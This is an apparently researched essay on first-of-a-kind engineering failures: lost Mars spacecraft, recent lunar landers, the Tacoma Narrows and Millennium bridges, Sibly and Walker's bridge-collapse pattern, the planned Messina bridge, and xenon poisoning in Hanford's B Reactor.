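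This explanation remains unproven. The board could not rule out a failed pressure regulator, a short circuit, or an explosive device that shot out of a valve and pierced a tank. JPL's *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified* lists some of the same alternatives. Telemetry (measurements sent by radio during flight) might have identified the cause, but none was sent during pressurization because nobody had qualified the transmitter's amplifier tubes to withstand the shock of the explosive valves used to pressurize the tanks. The board thought the design was generally sound, but faulted NASA for treating a one-of-a-kind spacecraft as a production-line model and buying it under a fixed-price contract.

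### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter, its second Mars orbiter after that one, to a far simpler mistake. The spacecraft used spinning flywheels to control its orientation. Sunlight pressing on the spacecraft made the wheels spin faster and faster, so it regularly fired small thrusters while it slowed them down. Each firing nudged the spacecraft off course, and the navigators at JPL had to allow for this.

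A program on the ground calculated the impulse of each thruster firing, which is force multiplied by time. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the specification required newton-seconds, but the program, supplied by the spacecraft's builder, Lockheed Martin, wrote pound-seconds. One pound of force equals 4.45 newtons, so a firing of 4.45 newton-seconds appeared in the file as 1, and the navigators' software underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.45.

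A single thruster firing had little effect, but the orbiter fired its thrusters 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. This happened because its one solar panel stuck out on one side, unlike the symmetrical panels of the earlier Mars Global Surveyor, so sunlight twisted the spacecraft more strongly. The engineers had planned to turn it over every day to cancel the effect, but they dropped the plan without telling the navigators.

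The navigators had several chances to find the error. For the first four months, formatting faults made the files unusable. Within a week of receiving the first usable files in April 1999, the navigators saw that something was wrong with the modelled firings. The cause was hard to see because radio tracking measures speed along the line between the spacecraft and Earth, and most of the thrust acted across that line. The spacecraft's own computer also calculated the firings, in the correct units, and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators did not learn that these figures existed until long after launch. They discussed the discrepancy by email instead of reporting it through the formal system.

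The last planned course correction, on 15 September, aimed for a closest approach of 226 kilometres above Mars. Over the next week, new estimates put it at 150 to 170 kilometres. An hour before arrival, the estimate was as low as 110 kilometres. The spacecraft could probably survive a pass at 80 kilometres. The team discussed an emergency fifth correction, but had not prepared or tested one, and there was no longer time to do so. On 23 September, the orbiter passed behind Mars 49 seconds earlier than predicted and never reappeared. Calculations with the right units gave a closest approach of 57 kilometres, deep enough in the atmosphere to destroy it.

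Engineers found the units error six days after the loss. Nothing about Mars had surprised them. Running one known thruster firing through all the ground software and checking the result by hand would have exposed the factor of 4.45, but the board found no sign of such an end-to-end test. In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, the laboratory's director, Edward Stone, referred to its inability to recognize and correct a simple error. The spacecraft's new design also contributed, because its lopsided panel required many more thruster firings and the navigators had assumed that it closely resembled its predecessor.

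### Mars Polar Lander

Mars Polar Lander was due to arrive ten weeks later. After losing the orbiter, JPL assembled more than 50 senior experts to look for anything that might destroy the lander too. They drew up a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. It included a false signal from the landing legs. Lockheed Martin described how it had designed and tested the software, and the experts were satisfied. On 3 December 1999, the lander turned away from Earth to enter the atmosphere, as planned, and was never heard from again.

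The probable cause was that same false signal. Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect the ground, so that the computer could switch off the engines at touchdown. The legs unfolded while the lander was still hanging from its parachute, and the jolt could make a sensor falsely register a touchdown. The software accepted the signal if it lasted for two consecutive readings. Most of the false signals in ground tests lasted that long, so JPL considered it almost certain that at least one leg had produced such a signal.

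The programmers had meant the software to ignore everything the sensors registered before the last 40 metres of the descent. It ignored the early signal at first but kept it in memory. When it started to use the touchdown data at 40 metres, it would have treated the stored signal as a landing and shut down the engines. The lander was falling at about 13 metres per second. With the engines off, Martian gravity of 3.7 metres per second squared would have raised its speed at impact to √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40), or about 22 metres per second, compared with the 2.4 metres per second planned in the design.

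Engineers knew about the false signals before launch. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, explains that the software was required to ignore such signals, but the requirements didn't specifically describe them. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) adds that no test plan included a check that the software was immune to them. Lockheed Martin carried out a full test of the legs, but the sensors were wired incorrectly and produced no signals. According to Spaceflight Now, technicians corrected the wiring but never repeated the test. Repeating it with the flight software running would very probably have exposed the fault.

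As with Mars Observer, no flight data can confirm the cause. The team had decided not to transmit during the descent to save money. JPL had little doubt about the engine shutdown, but it classed six other explanations as plausible, including a steep slope at the landing site and a loss of control as propellant moved between the tanks. It also rated the preparation of 44 lander functions and found 14 inadequate, although a project would normally launch with none. So the lander might well have crashed even with correct touchdown software.

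The team was badly short of money and people. NASA had asked it to land on Mars for about half the cost of Mars Pathfinder, which had already been cheap. Much of the development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and some important areas depended on one person. An outside panel thought the failed missions were underfunded by about 30 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*. This loss is therefore weaker evidence of what a competent team with enough time and money would have missed.

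Two small probes called Deep Space 2 travelled with the lander. They were designed to hit the ground at about 200 metres per second, without parachutes, and push instruments up to a metre into the soil. The team had cancelled a planned impact test of a complete, powered probe, and senior managers had accepted the risk. Neither probe made radio contact. JPL identified four plausible explanations, ranging from electronics broken on impact to a bounce off unexpectedly hard ground, but could not determine which was correct.

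### The InSight heat probe

NASA's InSight lander reached Mars safely in November 2018. It carried a heat probe from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) to measure how much heat escapes from the planet's interior. The probe's main part was the "mole", a spike about 40 centimetres long with a hammer inside. The mole was supposed to hammer itself up to 5 metres into the ground, pulling a ribbon of temperature sensors behind it.

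Each hammer blow drove the mole down, but the recoil pushed it back up. The designers relied on friction with the surrounding soil to absorb the recoil. Loose sand provides this friction because the grains fall in around the mole and grip its sides, but the upper soil at InSight's landing site stuck together in a crust. When the mole started hammering in February 2019, it opened a small pit around itself, lost its grip and bounced in place after going down about 35 centimetres.

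The team spent nearly two years trying to help the mole dig. Engineers used the lander's robotic arm, which they had not designed for this job, to press first on the mole's side and then on its top. By January 2021, the mole was just below the surface. It hammered 500 more times without getting any deeper, and the team gave up.

DLR based the design on soils seen by earlier missions and tested moles in sand and artificial Martian soil. An older DLR mole had travelled on Beagle 2 and was lost with it, so nobody had ever used one on Mars. Crusted soil was a known possibility because the Viking landers had found it in 1976. A test in weakly cemented soil would have shown that the mole could lose its grip, but the team would have had to guess which soil to test, because pictures from orbit could not show how the top half metre of the site would behave. The team could not learn this before reaching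 Mars, whereas engineers on Earth could have found the probable faults of the three lost spacecraft. A mole that worked in a wider range of soils would have been the best protection.

InSight itself was a success, and its seismometer recorded more than 1,300 quakes. In a count of missions, the failed heat probe disappears.

### Viking 1

Viking 1 was already a success when NASA lost it. The lander reached Mars on 20 July 1976 for a 90-day mission and was still working six years later. In November 1982, controllers sent it new software to improve how it charged its deteriorating batteries, but they accidentally overwrote data it used to point its antenna, and it lost contact with Earth.

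Controllers knew roughly what had happened, and for about four months they sent commands based on where they thought the antenna was pointing, but none worked. They needed the radio link to undo their mistake, and the mistake had broken that link. Writers on AI risk have since used this loss and that of Mars Observer as analogies.

Controllers had all the information they needed on Earth to prevent the error. They could have compared the update with a list of the memory already in use, or loaded it into a duplicate of the lander's computer and checked that the antenna still tracked Earth. The lander had operated successfully for years, but that did not make the new command safe, because the lander had never run it.

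### Landings on the Moon since 2013

The Moon is an easier place to practise than Mars. A lander can get there within days or weeks, and a signal takes little more than a second each way. Soviet and American landers first touched down softly in 1966. After the Soviet Luna 24 in 1976, nobody tried again until China landed Chang'e 3 in December 2013. Most of the teams that have tried since then had never landed there before, though they knew it could be done.

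From then until June 2025, nine organizations launched 15 missions meant to make a soft landing. The table shows each organization's first two attempts.

| Organization | First attempt | Second attempt by June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China's space agency | Chang'e 3, 2013: landed | Chang'e 4, 2019: landed |
| SpaceIL (Israel, private) | Beresheet, 2019: crashed | None |
| India's space agency | Chandrayaan-2, 2019: crashed | Chandrayaan-3, 2023: landed |
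| ispace (Japan, private) | Hakuto-R Mission 1, 2023: crashed | Resilience, 2025: crashed |
| Russia's space agency | Luna-25, 2023: crashed | None |
| Astrobotic (US, private) | Peregrine, 2024: leaked propellant, never attempted to land | None |
| Japan's space agency | SLIM, 2024: landed on its nose, but worked | None |
| Intuitive Machines (US, private) | Odysseus, 2024: tipped over, but sent data | Athena, 2025: landed on its side and soon lost power |
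| Firefly Aerospace (US, private) | Blue Ghost, 2025: landed | None |

China also landed Chang'e 5 in 2020 and Chang'e 6 in 2024. In all, six landers came down upright and worked, three ended up on their side or nose, and six were lost. Of the nine first attempts, five were lost (56 percent) and only two were fully successful. With so few cases, the 95 percent interval for the loss rate runs from 27 to 81 percent. Of the six later attempts, one was lost and four were fully successful, but three of those four successes were Chinese.

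Private companies flew seven of the 15 missions and made only one upright landing. Space Daily's *Every private lander that reached the lunar surface before 2025 either crashed* (2026) reports that Blue Ghost, the exception, operated for 346 hours of lunar daylight. It had launched on the same Falcon 9 rocket as Resilience, which crashed three months later, according to 24.hu's *Megerősítették, hogy a Holdba csapódott a SpaceX rakétája* (2026). These companies had much smaller budgets than the national agencies, so their results reflect both inexperience and low spending.

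Several landers expected in 2026 had not flown by the autumn. China postponed Chang'e-7 from August 2026 until at least 2027, according to The Blaze's *Shocking moon shot setback throws the space race into chaos* (2026). Griffin, the larger lander Astrobotic designed after Peregrine, was still on the ground in October. NASA (2026), which now calls it a Voyager Technologies lander, reported that it had passed a series of critical tests. Other companies had also planned landings for 2026, so these figures could change by the end of the year. Russia's next lunar mission, Luna-26, is an orbiter, according to David's *Can Russia make a lunar comeback in 2028?* (2026), so it will not be a second landing attempt.

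### How second attempts fared

NASA recovered from the loss of all three Mars spacecraft. Mars Global Surveyor, launched in 1996, carried copies of five of Mars Observer's seven instruments and worked for nearly a decade. Mars Climate Orbiter carried a sixth, which was lost again with that spacecraft. NASA's next orbiter, Mars Odyssey, reached Mars in 2001.

When Mars Polar Lander was lost, a similar lander was already under construction for 2001. JPL gave its builders a long list of changes, which included fixing the touchdown software, correcting a radar that might mistake the falling heat shield for the ground, keeping the propellant lines from freezing and adding radio contact during the descent. NASA cancelled the 2001 landing, but the spacecraft eventually flew as Phoenix and landed in 2008. InSight used much the same design ten years later. The inquiry into the loss of Mars Polar Lander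 thus led to corrections for many possible faults, most of which had probably played no part in the crash.

India also succeeded after a thorough redesign. During Chandrayaan-2's descent, the engines produced slightly more thrust than expected, and the lander could not correct the accumulated errors quickly enough. For Chandrayaan-3, the engineers planned for more kinds of failure and gave the lander stronger legs, more fuel and a much larger landing area.

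Europe lost two landers at Mars. Pictures from orbit later showed that the first, Beagle 2, had reached the surface but had not opened all its solar panels. The next, Schiaparelli, crashed in 2016. A sensor that measured its rotation stayed at its maximum reading for about a second, longer than the engineers had expected, so the computer calculated that the lander was already below ground. The computer then released the parachute and stopped the braking engines while the lander was still several kilometres up.

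Two private companies each had trouble measuring altitude on two landing attempts. When the first ispace lander flew over the rim of a crater, its measured altitude jumped by about 3 kilometres. The software classified the sensor as faulty and ignored it, and the lander ran out of fuel high above the ground. The company had changed the landing site late in development and had not adequately simulated the new approach, much as the Ariane 5 team had not tested its guidance box on the new trajectory. On ispace's second attempt, the laser rangefinder delivered its measurements too late. Intuitive Machines landed Odysseus without its own laser rangefinders because nobody had released a safety switch before launch. The lasers on its next lander, Athena, worked, but their readings were too noisy to be reliable.

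India spent nearly four years between its landing attempts, ispace about two and Intuitive Machines one. The longer intervals may have helped, but three teams are far too few to prove it, and the Indian agency also had more money and people. Both companies had corrected the fault that spoiled their first landing, but neither could yet measure altitude reliably.

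## Bridges longer or lighter than any before

Engineers usually build a large bridge only once, but unlike a Mars team, they can inspect and strengthen it after it opens. At Tacoma Narrows, in Washington State, they had four months to do so before the wind destroyed their bridge.

### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, a suspension bridge, opened on 1 July 1940 and collapsed on 7 November. Its main span of 853 metres was the third longest in the world, but its most unusual feature was its light, narrow deck, which had only two traffic lanes. The deck was 11.9 metres wide, with solid steel girders 2.4 metres deep along its edges, so the span was 72 times the deck's width and 350 times its depth. For the Golden Gate Bridge, which had opened three years earlier with a longer span, the ratios are 47 and 168.

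Suspension bridges had become more slender throughout the 1930s, partly because two lanes were enough in remote places, as the engineer and historian Henry Petroski explained in American Scientist in 2004. Deflection theory, which the Tacoma bridge's designer, Leon Moisseiff, had helped to develop, also seemed to justify slender designs. Older calculations relied on a stiff deck to keep the bridge in shape under traffic, but deflection theory also accounted for the cables. When a truck pushes down one part of the deck, the tension in the cables resists the change of shape, so the deck needs less stiffness of its own. The state's engineers had planned trusses 7.6 metres deep for the Tacoma bridge, and Moisseiff's shallow girders made it much cheaper.

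The theory worked for traffic and the steady sideways pressure of wind. It did not cover wind that sets a deck in motion, although wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, had studied those failures and added diagonal stay cables to his own bridges to limit such motion. Later designers thought the stays were redundant and left them out.

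The Tacoma deck rose and fell in waves even before it opened, and drivers nicknamed the bridge Galloping Gertie. Other slender bridges of the period also moved unexpectedly, and engineers added cables to steady them but did not agree on where the cables should go. At Tacoma, they tied the deck to concrete blocks on the shore, but the ties soon snapped. Frederick Farquharson of the University of Washington finished testing models only days before the collapse. He proposed cutting holes in the girders or covering them with curved panels so air would pass more smoothly.

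On the last morning, the wind reached about 68 kilometres an hour. After the deck had moved in vertical waves for hours, a band holding one of the main cables at mid-span slipped, and the deck began to twist. One half tilted left while the other tilted right, and they switched directions about every two and a half seconds. The roadway eventually sloped by as much as 45 degrees. About an hour later, the centre of the span fell into the water.

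### Flutter and resonance

The deck failed through flutter, a motion that takes its energy from a steady wind. When something tilts the deck so that its windward edge rises, the air can't flow smoothly around the blunt edge. It separates and swirls across the deck, changing the pressures above and below. These changes take a moment to build up, and by then the deck may already be twisting back. If the delay makes the air push mostly in the direction the deck is moving, the wind adds energy to each twist.

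Damping, mainly friction in the structure, removes energy. Below a critical wind speed, it removes more than the wind adds, and the twisting dies away. Above that speed, each twist is larger than the last. In lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, this becomes an equation for the angle of twist *θ*:

*θ*″ + (*b* − *a*)*θ*′ + *ω*²*θ* = 0

Here *b* is the damping, *a* is the effect of the wind, which depends on its speed, and *ω* is the natural frequency of the twisting. If *a* is greater than *b*, the peaks grow in proportion to e^(*kt*), where *k* = (*a* − *b*)/2. For example, if *a* exceeds *b* by 0.02 per second, the twisting doubles every 69 seconds, which is roughly 14 cycles at Tacoma's frequency.

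Many physics textbooks instead attribute the collapse to simple resonance, which happens when an outside force pulses at an object's natural frequency, like someone pushing a swing at the right moments. The force is usually said to come from vortices, which form as wind passes an obstacle. But vortices would have left the Tacoma deck about once a second, while a full cycle of twisting took about five seconds. An article in Physics Today cites a 1991 paper by the engineers K. Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan, which attributed the failure to the wind amplifying the deck's twisting. It also cites Bernard Feldman, who found no resonance in how the size of the twisting depended on wind speed. Vortices may still have caused the milder vertical waves of the previous months.

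Keeping the frequency of the vortices away from the deck's natural frequencies can prevent resonance but not flutter, which needs no pulsing force. After the collapse, engineers built a replacement with the same span but four lanes and open trusses 10 metres deep. Wind-tunnel tests also became a normal part of suspension bridge design.

### The thirty-year pattern

In 1977, the British engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker published *Structural accidents and their causes*, which placed Tacoma Narrows in a series of major bridge collapses. They examined 143 accidents, according to Brady, an engineer writing for Engineers Ireland. Sibly's thesis concentrated on four large metal bridges and briefly discussed a fifth case, the 1970 failures of steel box girders, which are hollow beams made of plates.

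| Collapse | Type of bridge | What was new | What the engineers misjudged | Years since the previous collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dee, 1847 | Cast-iron girders with wrought-iron ties | Longest of its type, at almost 30 metres | How the girders and ties worked together | |
| Tay, 1879 | Iron truss | Longest bridge overall, but no record span | Wind force and the strength of the bracing | 32 |
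| Quebec, 1907 | Steel cantilever | Longest span of any bridge, at 549 metres | The bridge's weight and the strength of its compressed members | 28 |
| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | Suspension | Very light, narrow deck | Flutter | 33 |
| Milford Haven and West Gate, 1970 | Steel box girder | Thin plates in long spans | Buckling of the plates during construction | 30 |

Sibly and Walker argued that engineers are careful when a type of bridge is new, but that once many examples have worked, designers build longer or lighter versions and forget which conditions the original method assumed. Eventually an effect that had been too small to matter becomes dominant. Sibly and Walker attributed the accidents to "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour", not to a failure to follow the accepted method.

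The Dee Bridge fits this explanation well. The government inspector who approved it disliked trussed iron girders but virtually admitted he had done so because so many similar bridges seemed to work. The bridge collapsed the next year, just after workers added gravel to its roadbed.

The Quebec Bridge fits this pattern too, but its engineers also made mistakes that a careful team should have caught. The consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, had lengthened the span from 488 to 549 metres, and nobody recalculated the weight until workers had built much of the structure. Cooper never visited the site. The chief designer, Peter Szlapka, visited but lacked the field experience to interpret the warning signs. The bridge collapsed with 86 workers on it, and 11 survived. A royal commission blamed disorganized work and too little respect for the size of the structure.

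The Tay Bridge is a poor example of a design that went too far beyond earlier ones, because other bridges already had spans as long. It fell at night with a train and 75 passengers on it. Its engineer, Thomas Bouch, had assumed a maximum wind force barely a fifth of what may have struck the bridge that night. A later study of photographs found broken fastenings, which suggests that passing trains had already shaken the structure loose. The head of the original inquiry called the bridge badly designed, built and maintained.

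Joachim Scheer's book *Failed Bridges* supports the idea that bridges fail because of effects their designers neglected. Scheer found hardly any recent failures that more detailed calculation could have prevented, as quoted in a review on The Happy Pontist (2010), a bridge engineer's blog. The engineers had either never considered the danger or been rash.

The regular timing is much harder to defend, because no one specified the five collapses in advance. If the first and last dates are fixed and the other three fall at random between them, all four gaps will be 28 to 33 years long only about once in 4,000 tries. But a list of 40 serious collapses over the same period would offer 8,436 ways to choose the middle three, so about two of those sets should be as evenly spaced by chance. Sibly and Walker had engineering reasons for their choice, but they too admitted that the interval might be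 a coincidence.

Choosing different collapses would break the pattern. A suspension bridge at Angers, in France, collapsed under marching soldiers in 1850, three years after the Dee bridge failed, and killed 226 of them. The centre span of the second Quebec Bridge fell during construction in 1916.

Petroski extended the pattern into a forecast that a major cable-stayed bridge would fail catastrophically around 2000, according to the Geophysical Institute in Alaska. (A cable-stayed bridge hangs its deck on straight cables from its towers.) None did. In 2004 he proposed that two swaying footbridges, in Paris and London, had fulfilled the prediction, although neither was cable-stayed and neither fell. When a road bridge in Minneapolis, a 40-year-old steel truss, collapsed in 2007, he told Discover that this "might still be in the range". A forecast that allows for a different type of bridge,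 a failure without a collapse and an error of seven years is very hard to prove wrong. Petroski expected the next test around 2030.

None of this refutes the mechanism, because engineers might overextend a successful design at irregular intervals. But five failures cannot show how dangerous that is without a count of the bridges that extended a design just as far and did not fail.

### Record spans that stood and fell

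One possible count covers every bridge that set a world record for the longest span of any bridge type, starting with the Menai Bridge in Wales. The table also includes the first Quebec Bridge, which would have set the record.

| Year | Bridge | Main span | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1826 | Menai, Wales | 176 m | Gale badly damaged the deck in 1839 |
| 1834 | Fribourg, Switzerland | 273 m | Stood |
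| 1849 | Wheeling, US | 308 m | Wind destroyed the deck in 1854 |
| 1851 | Queenston–Lewiston, Canada–US | 318 m | Wind destroyed the deck in 1864 |
| 1866 | Cincinnati, US | 322 m | Stood |
| 1869 | Niagara–Clifton, Canada–US | About 385 m | Wind destroyed the deck in 1889 |
| 1883 | Brooklyn, US | 486 m | Stood |
| 1890 | Forth, Scotland | 521 m | Stood |
| 1907 | Quebec, first attempt | 549 m | Collapsed during construction |
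| 1917 | Quebec, second attempt | 549 m | Centre span fell in 1916, then stood |
| 1929 | Ambassador, US–Canada | 564 m | Stood |
| 1931 | George Washington, US | 1,067 m | Stood |
| 1937 | Golden Gate, US | 1,280 m | Stood, with bracing added in the 1950s |
| 1964 | Verrazzano-Narrows, US | 1,298 m | Stood |
| 1981 | Humber, England | 1,410 m | Stood |
| 1998 | Akashi Kaikyō, Japan | 1,991 m | Stood |
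| 2022 | 1915 Çanakkale, Turkey | 2,023 m | Standing |

Three of the six record spans before 1883 lost their decks to wind. One of the 11 attempts since then collapsed outright (9 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 2 to 38 percent). Counting the 1916 accident as a failure too doubles the rate. Experienced developers lost 28 percent of their new rockets, but the bridge and rocket samples are both so small that the true rates could be the same.

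The list may also miss abandoned attempts at a record. Still, the long run of successes since 1917 makes it unlikely that spans longer than any before usually collapse. The George Washington Bridge nearly doubled the previous record and stood. Its wide, very heavy deck gave it margin against wind as well as traffic.

Tacoma Narrows is not in the table because two longer spans were already standing. The Tay Bridge and the box girders of 1970 are also missing. The builders of these bridges went beyond past experience in other ways, or built badly. A fairer test of Sibly and Walker's idea would need a list of bridges with unusually slender decks or thin plates, including those that stayed up. Sibly acknowledged that predicting such accidents would take a great deal of data.

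### The Millennium Bridge

London's Millennium Bridge opened to pedestrians on 10 June 2000. It is 333 metres long in three spans, which was not a record either. Its designers wanted it to look like a thin blade, so they kept the cables almost flat, with a rise of only 2.3 metres over the 144-metre central span. *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an Ingenia article by two engineers from Arup, the firm that designed the bridge, reports that up to 100,000 people crossed on the first day. The bridge swayed sideways when crowded, by up to 7 centimetres according to ENR, and some people had to hold on to the railings. The owners closed it two days later.

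Arup had checked the bridge for vertical vibration, and it behaved as predicted. But walkers also push sideways, left and right in turn, with about a tenth of the vertical force. When a deck is already moving, each walker on average pushes a little in the direction of its motion, so the sideways pushes of a crowd add up instead of largely cancelling out, as designers had assumed. This works like negative damping. As with flutter, the motion grows once walkers add more energy than damping removes.

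Arup's tests on the closed bridge led to a formula for the largest number of walkers it could safely carry. Low and Burnton, in *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, give it as

*N* = 4π*cfM* / (*μk*)

where *c* is the damping as a fraction of critical damping (the amount that just stops a structure from swinging back and forth), *f* is the frequency of the sideways motion and *M* is the mass taking part in it. The factor *μ* allows for where people are standing, since those near the middle of a span have more effect than those at the ends. It is 0.5 for a crowd spread evenly along a simple span. The last term, *k*, is the sideways force per walker for each metre per second of deck motion, and the tests suggested a value of about 300 newton-seconds per metre.

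For the northern span, *f* is about 1.035 cycles per second and *M* about 113,000 kilograms. With damping of 1 percent (*c* = 0.01), the formula gives

*N* = 4π × 0.01 × 1.035 × 113,000 / (0.5 × 300) ≈ 98 walkers.

In a test on that span, the deck moved only slightly until 166 people were walking on it, and then the motion suddenly became violent enough to stop the test. Newland writes in *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge* that the span could hold perhaps 700 people. The gap between 98 and 166 is not surprising, because doubling the damping doubles the calculated limit, and engineers rarely know the damping of a new bridge well. Low and Burnton report that the swaying did not always begin as soon as the crowd passed the limit. Something such as a gust might have to start it.

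Arup chose to add damping because stiffening the bridge enough would have required large extra structures. The engineers installed 37 fluid-filled dampers, which work like shock absorbers, and more than 50 weights on springs. These were meant to raise the sideways damping from 1 percent or less to between 15 and 20 percent. According to the formula, that increases the safe number of walkers at least fifteenfold. Two thousand people walked across in a final test in January 2002, and the measured motion was typically less than a sixth of the agreed limit. The bridge reopened the following month.

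Arup initially thought that the swaying grew because people fell into step with the deck. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, argue that this confuses cause and effect. If two people push the deck equally hard in opposite directions, their pushes cancel. But if the deck moves left while their feet are on it, one person's leg becomes more upright and pushes sideways less, while the other's leans further and pushes more. This leaves a net push to the left, the direction the deck is already moving, without either person changing pace.

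In the researchers' simulations, large vibrations began when the walkers' negative damping cancelled the bridge's own damping, and walkers fell into step only afterwards, if at all. Observations of other bridges support this. On the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol, a crowd set off two sideways motions with different frequencies at once, and neither matched the average walking pace. The structure of Arup's formula remains largely intact, because the limit is still the bridge's damping divided by the average effect of one walker. But the research changes which bridges engineers should worry about. In the newer models, a bridge that sways 0.4 times a second may be unsafe, whereas the old explanation suggests it is safe because people are unlikely to slow their steps enough to match it.

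Engineers could have known about the effect before 2000. A film from 1975 shows the Auckland Harbour Bridge in New Zealand swaying under a crowd of demonstrators, and Belykh and colleagues list about 30 bridges with similar trouble, some of them more recent. Yet few bridge designers had heard of the effect, and no one had measured the force well enough to calculate a limit. A designer who had read everything would have recognized the danger but still needed crowd tests to find *k*.

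The choice of test also matters. Before the Solferino footbridge opened in Paris in 1999, 150 people danced on it to a beat meant to reveal vibrations. It still swayed when it opened, and it closed the same day.

Publishing the cause did not prevent later mistakes. The Squibb Park Bridge in Brooklyn opened in 2013, swayed and bounced, and closed for repairs. It reopened in 2017, but its owner demolished it two years later. In a 2025 preprint, *Structural lateral dynamic stability requirements due to pedestrian loading*, Czaplewski and Bocian calculate that as few as four people walking at a normal or fast pace could have made one of the bridge's spans unstable. They assumed a value for the damping because no measurements were available. They also complain that European design codes still rely on the idea that people fall into step.

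### Designing for an untested length

The 1915 Çanakkale Bridge holds the record for the longest main span, but its span is only 32 metres, or 1.6 percent, longer than that of the Akashi Kaikyō Bridge. Its deck is two parallel boxes separated by a gap, which evens out the air pressure above and below and so raises the wind speed at which flutter begins. Engineers had already used this kind of deck on other long bridges. Akashi Kaikyō was a much larger step, with a main span 41 percent longer than the Humber Bridge's, and its designers tested a 1:100 scale model of the whole bridge in a specially built wind tunnel.

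Italy plans a bridge across the Strait of Messina, between Sicily and the mainland, with a main span of 3,300 metres, 63 percent longer than the current record. Its deck would have three boxes separated by gaps, one box for trains and two for road traffic. Engineers can test a model of the deck in a wind tunnel, but air does not flow around a small model exactly as it would around the real deck. These tests also show only the effects of wind, not the sideways force of a crowd.

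So far, the project's setbacks have been legal and financial. A government committee approved the final design in August 2025, but two months later Italy's Court of Auditors refused to register the approval, which cannot take effect without registration. Il Post's *Cosa non va nel progetto del ponte sullo Stretto* (2025) lists unjustified cost increases, exemptions from environmental rules and incomplete documents among the problems. Corriere della Calabria's *Il Ponte sullo Stretto e i dubbi della Corte dei Conti* (2026) also mentions changes to the contract and a missing opinion on tolls from the transport regulator.

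One objection does concern the engineering review. The opinion of Italy's public works council was out of date, according to CanaleSicilia's *Ponte sullo Stretto, iter avanti dopo lo stop della Corte dei conti* (2026), and the transport ministry has asked for a new one. An opposition politician, Angelo Bonelli, accused the government of having the council review only a report by the company that designed the bridge, so that it would not assess the whole project (quoted in CityNow's *Cdm, via libera al decreto sul Ponte*, 2026). If he is right, the new opinion will be a weaker check on an unprecedented design.

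The ministry first aimed for a new approval by the end of May 2026. In September, the head of the company in charge of the bridge was aiming for approval in October, a start to construction by the end of the year, and an opening in 2034, at a cost of about €13.5 billion (L'Urlo's *Ponte sullo Stretto, si riparte dal CIPESS* (2026)). When the University of Messina opened its 2026–27 academic year, the Court's president said the committee had not yet adopted a new decision and the Court was still waiting for the documents (Tempostretto's *Ponte sullo Stretto, Carlino*).

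## The first reactors of a new type

The first reactors of a new type have surprised their builders, often hours, months or years after the chain reaction began. This happened even though a reactor, unlike a bridge that has to carry its own weight as soon as it is finished, can start at almost no power. Its operators can then raise the power in steps and stop if something looks wrong.

When a neutron splits a uranium or plutonium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and two or three new neutrons. Some of these escape, and others are absorbed by the coolant, the structure or the control rods, which operators push in to slow the reaction. If an average of one neutron from each split splits another nucleus, the reaction sustains itself and the reactor is critical. If the average is even slightly lower, the reaction dies out.

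### Hanford's B Reactor

B Reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, was the world's first full-scale reactor for making plutonium. The chemical company DuPont designed and built it for the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme of the Second World War. According to the Department of Energy (2020), the reactor was a 1,200-ton block of graphite with 2,004 aluminium tubes running through it. The tubes held uranium fuel and cooling water, and the graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to split uranium. DuPont could draw on experiments in Chicago and on X-10, a pilot reactor in Tennessee. But X-10 produced only a few megawatts of heat, whereas DuPont designed B Reactor to produce 250.

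Workers loaded fuel on 13 September 1944, less than a year after construction began, according to Hanford Site's *B Reactor*. Operators started the reactor on 26 September. After a few hours at power, the reaction began to weaken. The operators withdrew control rods to compensate, but the next day the reaction stopped. Some hours later the reactor ran again, then faded a second time.

The cause was xenon-135, a gas that forms in the fuel. About 6 percent of uranium splits produce iodine-135, which turns into xenon-135 with a half-life of 6.6 hours. A xenon-135 nucleus absorbs slow neutrons about 4,000 times as readily as a nucleus of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains the reaction. A fresh reactor contains no xenon, so it starts normally. As the gas builds up, it absorbs more neutrons, until too few remain to keep the reaction going. After the shutdown, the xenon decays with a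 half-life of about nine hours, and eventually the reactor can start again.

Xenon-135 also disappears when it captures a neutron, because this turns it into a form that absorbs very little. Once the amount of xenon is steady, the number of neutrons it takes for each split nucleus is

*γσφ* / (*λ* + *σφ*)

Here *γ* is the share of splits that lead to xenon-135 (about 0.065), *λ* is xenon-135's decay rate (2.1 × 10⁻⁵ per second), *σ* measures how readily it captures neutrons (2.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ square centimetres), and *φ* is the number of neutrons crossing each square centimetre per second. If *φ* is 3 × 10¹¹, roughly the level in X-10, xenon absorbs about 0.2 neutrons for every 100 splits, which is easy to overlook. At ten times that level, roughly what B Reactor needed for full power, it absorbs about 1.8. The operators had not yet filled all the tubes, so the reactor had few neutrons to spare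 and stopped well below its design power.

Crawford Greenewalt, DuPont's liaison to the project's physicists, plotted the changes overnight and recognized the pattern of radioactive decay. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Control Room* describes how the physicist John Wheeler then traced the trouble to iodine turning into xenon, and how Enrico Fermi calculated that more fuel would overcome it.

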